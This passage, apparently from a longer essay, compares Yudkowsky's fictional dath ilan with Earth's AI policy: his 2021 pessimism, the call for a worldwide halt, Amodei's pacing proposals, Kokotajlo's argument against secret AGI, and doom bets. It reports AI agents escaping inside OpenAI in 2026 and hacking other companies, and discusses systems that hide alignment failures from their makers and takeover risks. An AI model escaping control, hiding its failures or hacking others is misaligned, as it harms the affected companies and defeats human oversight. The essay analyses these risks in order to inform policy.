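Another reader argued that intelligence does not free people from bad incentives and may only make them better at playing a harmful game. In drug regulation, for example, cleverer regulators find more errors in applications, cleverer companies hide their errors better, and patients still wait too long for good medicines. Someone replied that clever patients would understand how the delays harmed them and would not accept the regulators' excuses. This person added that most such situations would disappear or never arise if the average citizen understood economics and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off. The first reader conceded that this might be correct.

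The reply works best for traps that voters can see. A population that understands the two chip companies' problem could vote for the fine, and would know why the companies might welcome it. The reply helps less with the Basement, because the public can't examine its incentives. Even if they understand economics well, researchers who have spent their whole careers there may be too slow to admit that an approach has failed, and managers who control a fifth of the world's talent may always find a reason to keep that talent for another decade.

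## What Yudkowsky thinks Earth can and cannot copy

### Why a few governments would not be enough

Yudkowsky mentioned the hidden base in the September 2021 chat while explaining why he had so little hope for Earth. A participant had asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, and he said it was technical. He argued that a handful of cooperating AI projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

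The participant replied that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had invented such a world in his fiction, "but Earth was never going to go down that route". He thought the remaining problem was technical at any remotely plausible level of coordination.

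The two of them disagree less than it seems, since both accept that a complete halt would remove the immediate danger. Yudkowsky rules out a halt and asks what a smaller group could do with its lead. Suppose the leading project needs five years to make its AGI safe and its nearest rival is two years behind. For the last three years, the rival could build an unsafe one. Adding governments to the group helps only if everyone outside it is slow, and outsiders can steal code. In one of his examples, Chinese, Russian and French spies all get a copy, China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, and France passes it to three French companies.

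Another participant asked whether the leaders could use an aligned AGI to stop the others. Yudkowsky thought any system powerful enough to do this would be too hard to align in the time available. Much of his case depends on this judgement, because if a fairly limited system could safely hold the others back, a few governments might be enough.

He also doubted that frightening the public would help. He said it might gain three months or two years, but asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He expected officials to use the fear to justify building their own AGI first. When someone pointed out that public disapproval had delayed human genetic engineering by much more than three months, he answered that the public had rejected the good uses along with the bad and pushed the science into other countries. In a preface added later, he conceded that pessimism about coordination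 can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try.

### From private research to a public campaign

In 2021 he wanted something closer to a small version of dath ilan's secret project. He wished that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would let researchers work in closed groups, publish nothing and still get promoted. If 150 people at a company all know an idea, he said, some of them will end up discussing it with outsiders over a beer.

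The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already tried working this way. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran it, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless the staff decided to release them. Two years later the institute said that its main research programme under this policy had largely failed, and by January 2024 it was putting policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, but it gave outsiders little chance to find mistakes in the work or rescue parts of it, and it didn't slow anybody else down.

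On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as another April Fools' joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). A year later, in TIME, he asked for a worldwide shutdown.

An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought the proposal was too weak. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

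Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt AIs that work only on biology, provided they did not learn from internet text or become able to talk and plan, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every one sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall to a thirty-second of its starting level within five years to keep AIs from becoming more capable.

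If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In the 2021 chat, he had said that a few governments could not prevent AGI if they weren't willing to start nuclear wars, and in the article he was proposing that governments take that risk. But in notes added over the next two days, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal, and that it would be impossible if every country had to sign voluntarily.

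He and Soares repeated the demand in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jon Bateman, interviewing Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, summed it up as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. In *The Problem*, the institute's free introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, takes this to mean that he sees no value in partial measures such as testing models for dangers.

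The Spectator's hostile review, *The end is nigh*, objects that the plan could easily start a nuclear war that wipes out humanity before AI can. The plan would require the great powers to trust one another, and China to accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his notes to the 2023 article, where he argues that countries should say in advance what they would use force over, because vagueness about this helped start both world wars. He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent does not address the reviewer's main worry, nuclear war.

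| | Dath ilan | Yudkowsky's proposals for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows | Keepers, legislators and the project's recruits | Everyone |
| Who decides | Representatives, at the highest Keeper's request and before hearing her reasons | Governments, through an open treaty |
| What stops | Progress in computing and other dangerous technologies | Large AI training runs and the clusters that run them |
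| Enforcement | One world government, surveillance and secrecy | Tracking of chips, a falling limit on computing power, and airstrikes |
| Who continues the research | About a fifth of the world's smart people, in a hidden project | Nobody on large general systems; perhaps some narrow AI for biology |

The largest difference is that Yudkowsky campaigns in public. Dath ilan's leaders acted before most people had thought of AGI, but companies on Earth advertise that they are trying to build it, so there is no secret left to keep. Earth also has no world government that could act quietly, and a threat against data centres deters only countries that have heard it. Dath ilan's Representatives approved the slowdown largely because they trusted the person asking. Earth has no one with the Keepers' reputation, so Yudkowsky has to give his reasons to people who don't already trust him. He wrote in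 2023 that politicians would accept so large a demand only if they realized that their own children would otherwise die.

His change of approach was also part of a wider one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, writes that people in AI safety gave a global pause little chance until about 2023, when ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI. The pause he describes would ideally last decades, and researchers would spend it on alignment or on raising human intelligence. Keltham guessed that the Basement might be doing the same two things. Alexander's fallback is for the leading careful companies to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts. This is close to the plan Yudkowsky considered hopeless in 2021. Alexander calls it dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree to stop.

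### Secrecy without a halt

Earth in late 2026 has some of dath ilan's secrecy but no shared halt to AI development. In November, the Axios article "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Dath ilan hid AGI so that nobody would build it, but these companies are still competing, and each keeps building new models while hiding its best one. Rivals can't see how far ahead a company is, which gives them a reason to hurry.

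Yudkowsky and Soares, with Duncan Sabien, give an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), their review of the year since their book came out. By their account, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI admitted this only at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than the company had first implied.

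The incident also helped change the mind of Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other is his fear that a swarm that behaved like OpenAI's but was more capable could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

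Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei notes that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support.

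Amodei says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that another year or two with today's models, which are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways, could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky, who had asked in 2021 what a delay would be for, has a delay of decades in mind and doubts that anyone can learn what they need from systems too weak to kill them.

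Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve later ones. The thirty years Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023 are more than a hundred times as long as either delay.

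Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race and preparing to go public. He says bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them. He argues that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic and earns a fifth of what the staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

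Karpf wrote before the second essay, and his complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is weaker now that Amodei has outlined a law. The point about evaluators still holds for any company that admits them voluntarily. It also applies to dath ilan, where the people best placed to check the secret project are Keepers and legislators who approved it.

Governments have at least started to discuss the matter openly. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and asked for practical solutions. This is far from a treaty, but it is more than Yudkowsky in 2021 expected public alarm to produce.

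### Whether the case against secret AGI applies to dath ilan

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the main argument against secret AGI development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected companies to keep AGI hidden for some months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether those systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop its makers from noticing them, and a single such failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

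Each person let into the secret makes both a leak and a correction more likely, and the arithmetic is the same for both. If each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, 36 reviewers have about a 30 percent chance of catching it, and 1,000 are almost certain to. Kokotajlo would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and have the company publish its argument that the models are safe, while keeping terrorists from obtaining them.

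This part of his case counts little against dath ilan's project, which has far more than a few dozen people and spends decades on theory. But having many reviewers helps less if they all make the same mistakes, as they may well do after a lifetime in one institution with the same teachers. Strict security could also limit each reviewer to a small part of the design.

His other argument, about power, is harder to answer. Even if the AGI works as intended, the few people who control it could use it to take over the government and later the world. Dath ilan's leaders already run the only government there is, and no foreign rival or free press could expose them. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation: leaders who fear a trial for their earlier decisions might ask their AIs how to avoid one. The Keepers would have the same motive, because they have hidden a great deal from a public that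 rehearses overthrowing its rulers every year. The story's defence is that Keepers are unusually trustworthy. Kokotajlo similarly once hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted.

Yudkowsky used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That reasoning does not apply to dath ilan, because it has no rivals and telling a billion people about AGI might create some.

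### A standard without a method

Yudkowsky often says that dath ilan coordinates better than Earth, but he seldom shows how, which leaves little for a reader who wants to improve Earth to copy. Dath ilan coordinates better partly because it has well-taught voters and a single world government. A reformer on Earth has to work with its existing voters and governments, and can't make everyone think like Yudkowsky.

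People usually defend dath ilan as a standard for comparison, like the ideal engine, which nobody can build but which shows engineers how much a real engine wastes. This defence is reasonable up to a point, and the comparison helps people notice that Earth has no body like the Keepers to which a second Szilard could take an idea. But dath ilan's efficiency depends on what one author finds plausible rather than on the laws of physics, so when Earth falls short of it, the fault may be in the story. Copying one part without the rest can also be a mistake, as the AI companies' secrecy shows.

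Bets on doom show how much work the missing method would take. Dath ilan's markets supposedly give honest odds on survival, although pessimists can't collect if they are right. One proposal for Earth is to pay the pessimists up front. For example, Bob gives Alice, a pessimist, $50,000 now, and she owes him $200,000 if the world survives five years.

Let p be Alice's probability of doom. Ignoring interest, her expected gain is

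50,000 − 200,000 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 75 percent. Bob gains on average if he puts doom below 75 percent. If many people made such bets and the terms moved until the two sides balanced, the terms ought to reveal what the market believes.

In practice they would also reveal several other things. If Alice can earn 5 percent a year on the money, her $50,000 grows to about $63,800, and she expects to gain if she puts the probability of doom above about 68 percent. She may also take the bet without believing in doom at all. To someone who expects to survive, it is a loan at about 32 percent a year, and people short of cash sometimes borrow at higher rates.

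Bob also has to consider whether Alice will pay, since she takes the money early in order to spend it. If he thinks she has a 40 percent chance of being broke in five years, he expects only $120,000 from her if the world survives, and he should refuse the bet unless he puts the chance of doom below about 58 percent. He could ask her to lock up $200,000 as security, but then she would have less to spend before the end than without the bet, and she would gain nothing by being right. The bet therefore appeals to a real pessimist only if it is unsecured, and then the price depends partly on her credit.

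Soares has made a similar trade without needing someone like Bob. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He has the money now and will be poorer later if he is wrong. This is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show whether he puts the probability of doom at 55 percent or 95 percent.
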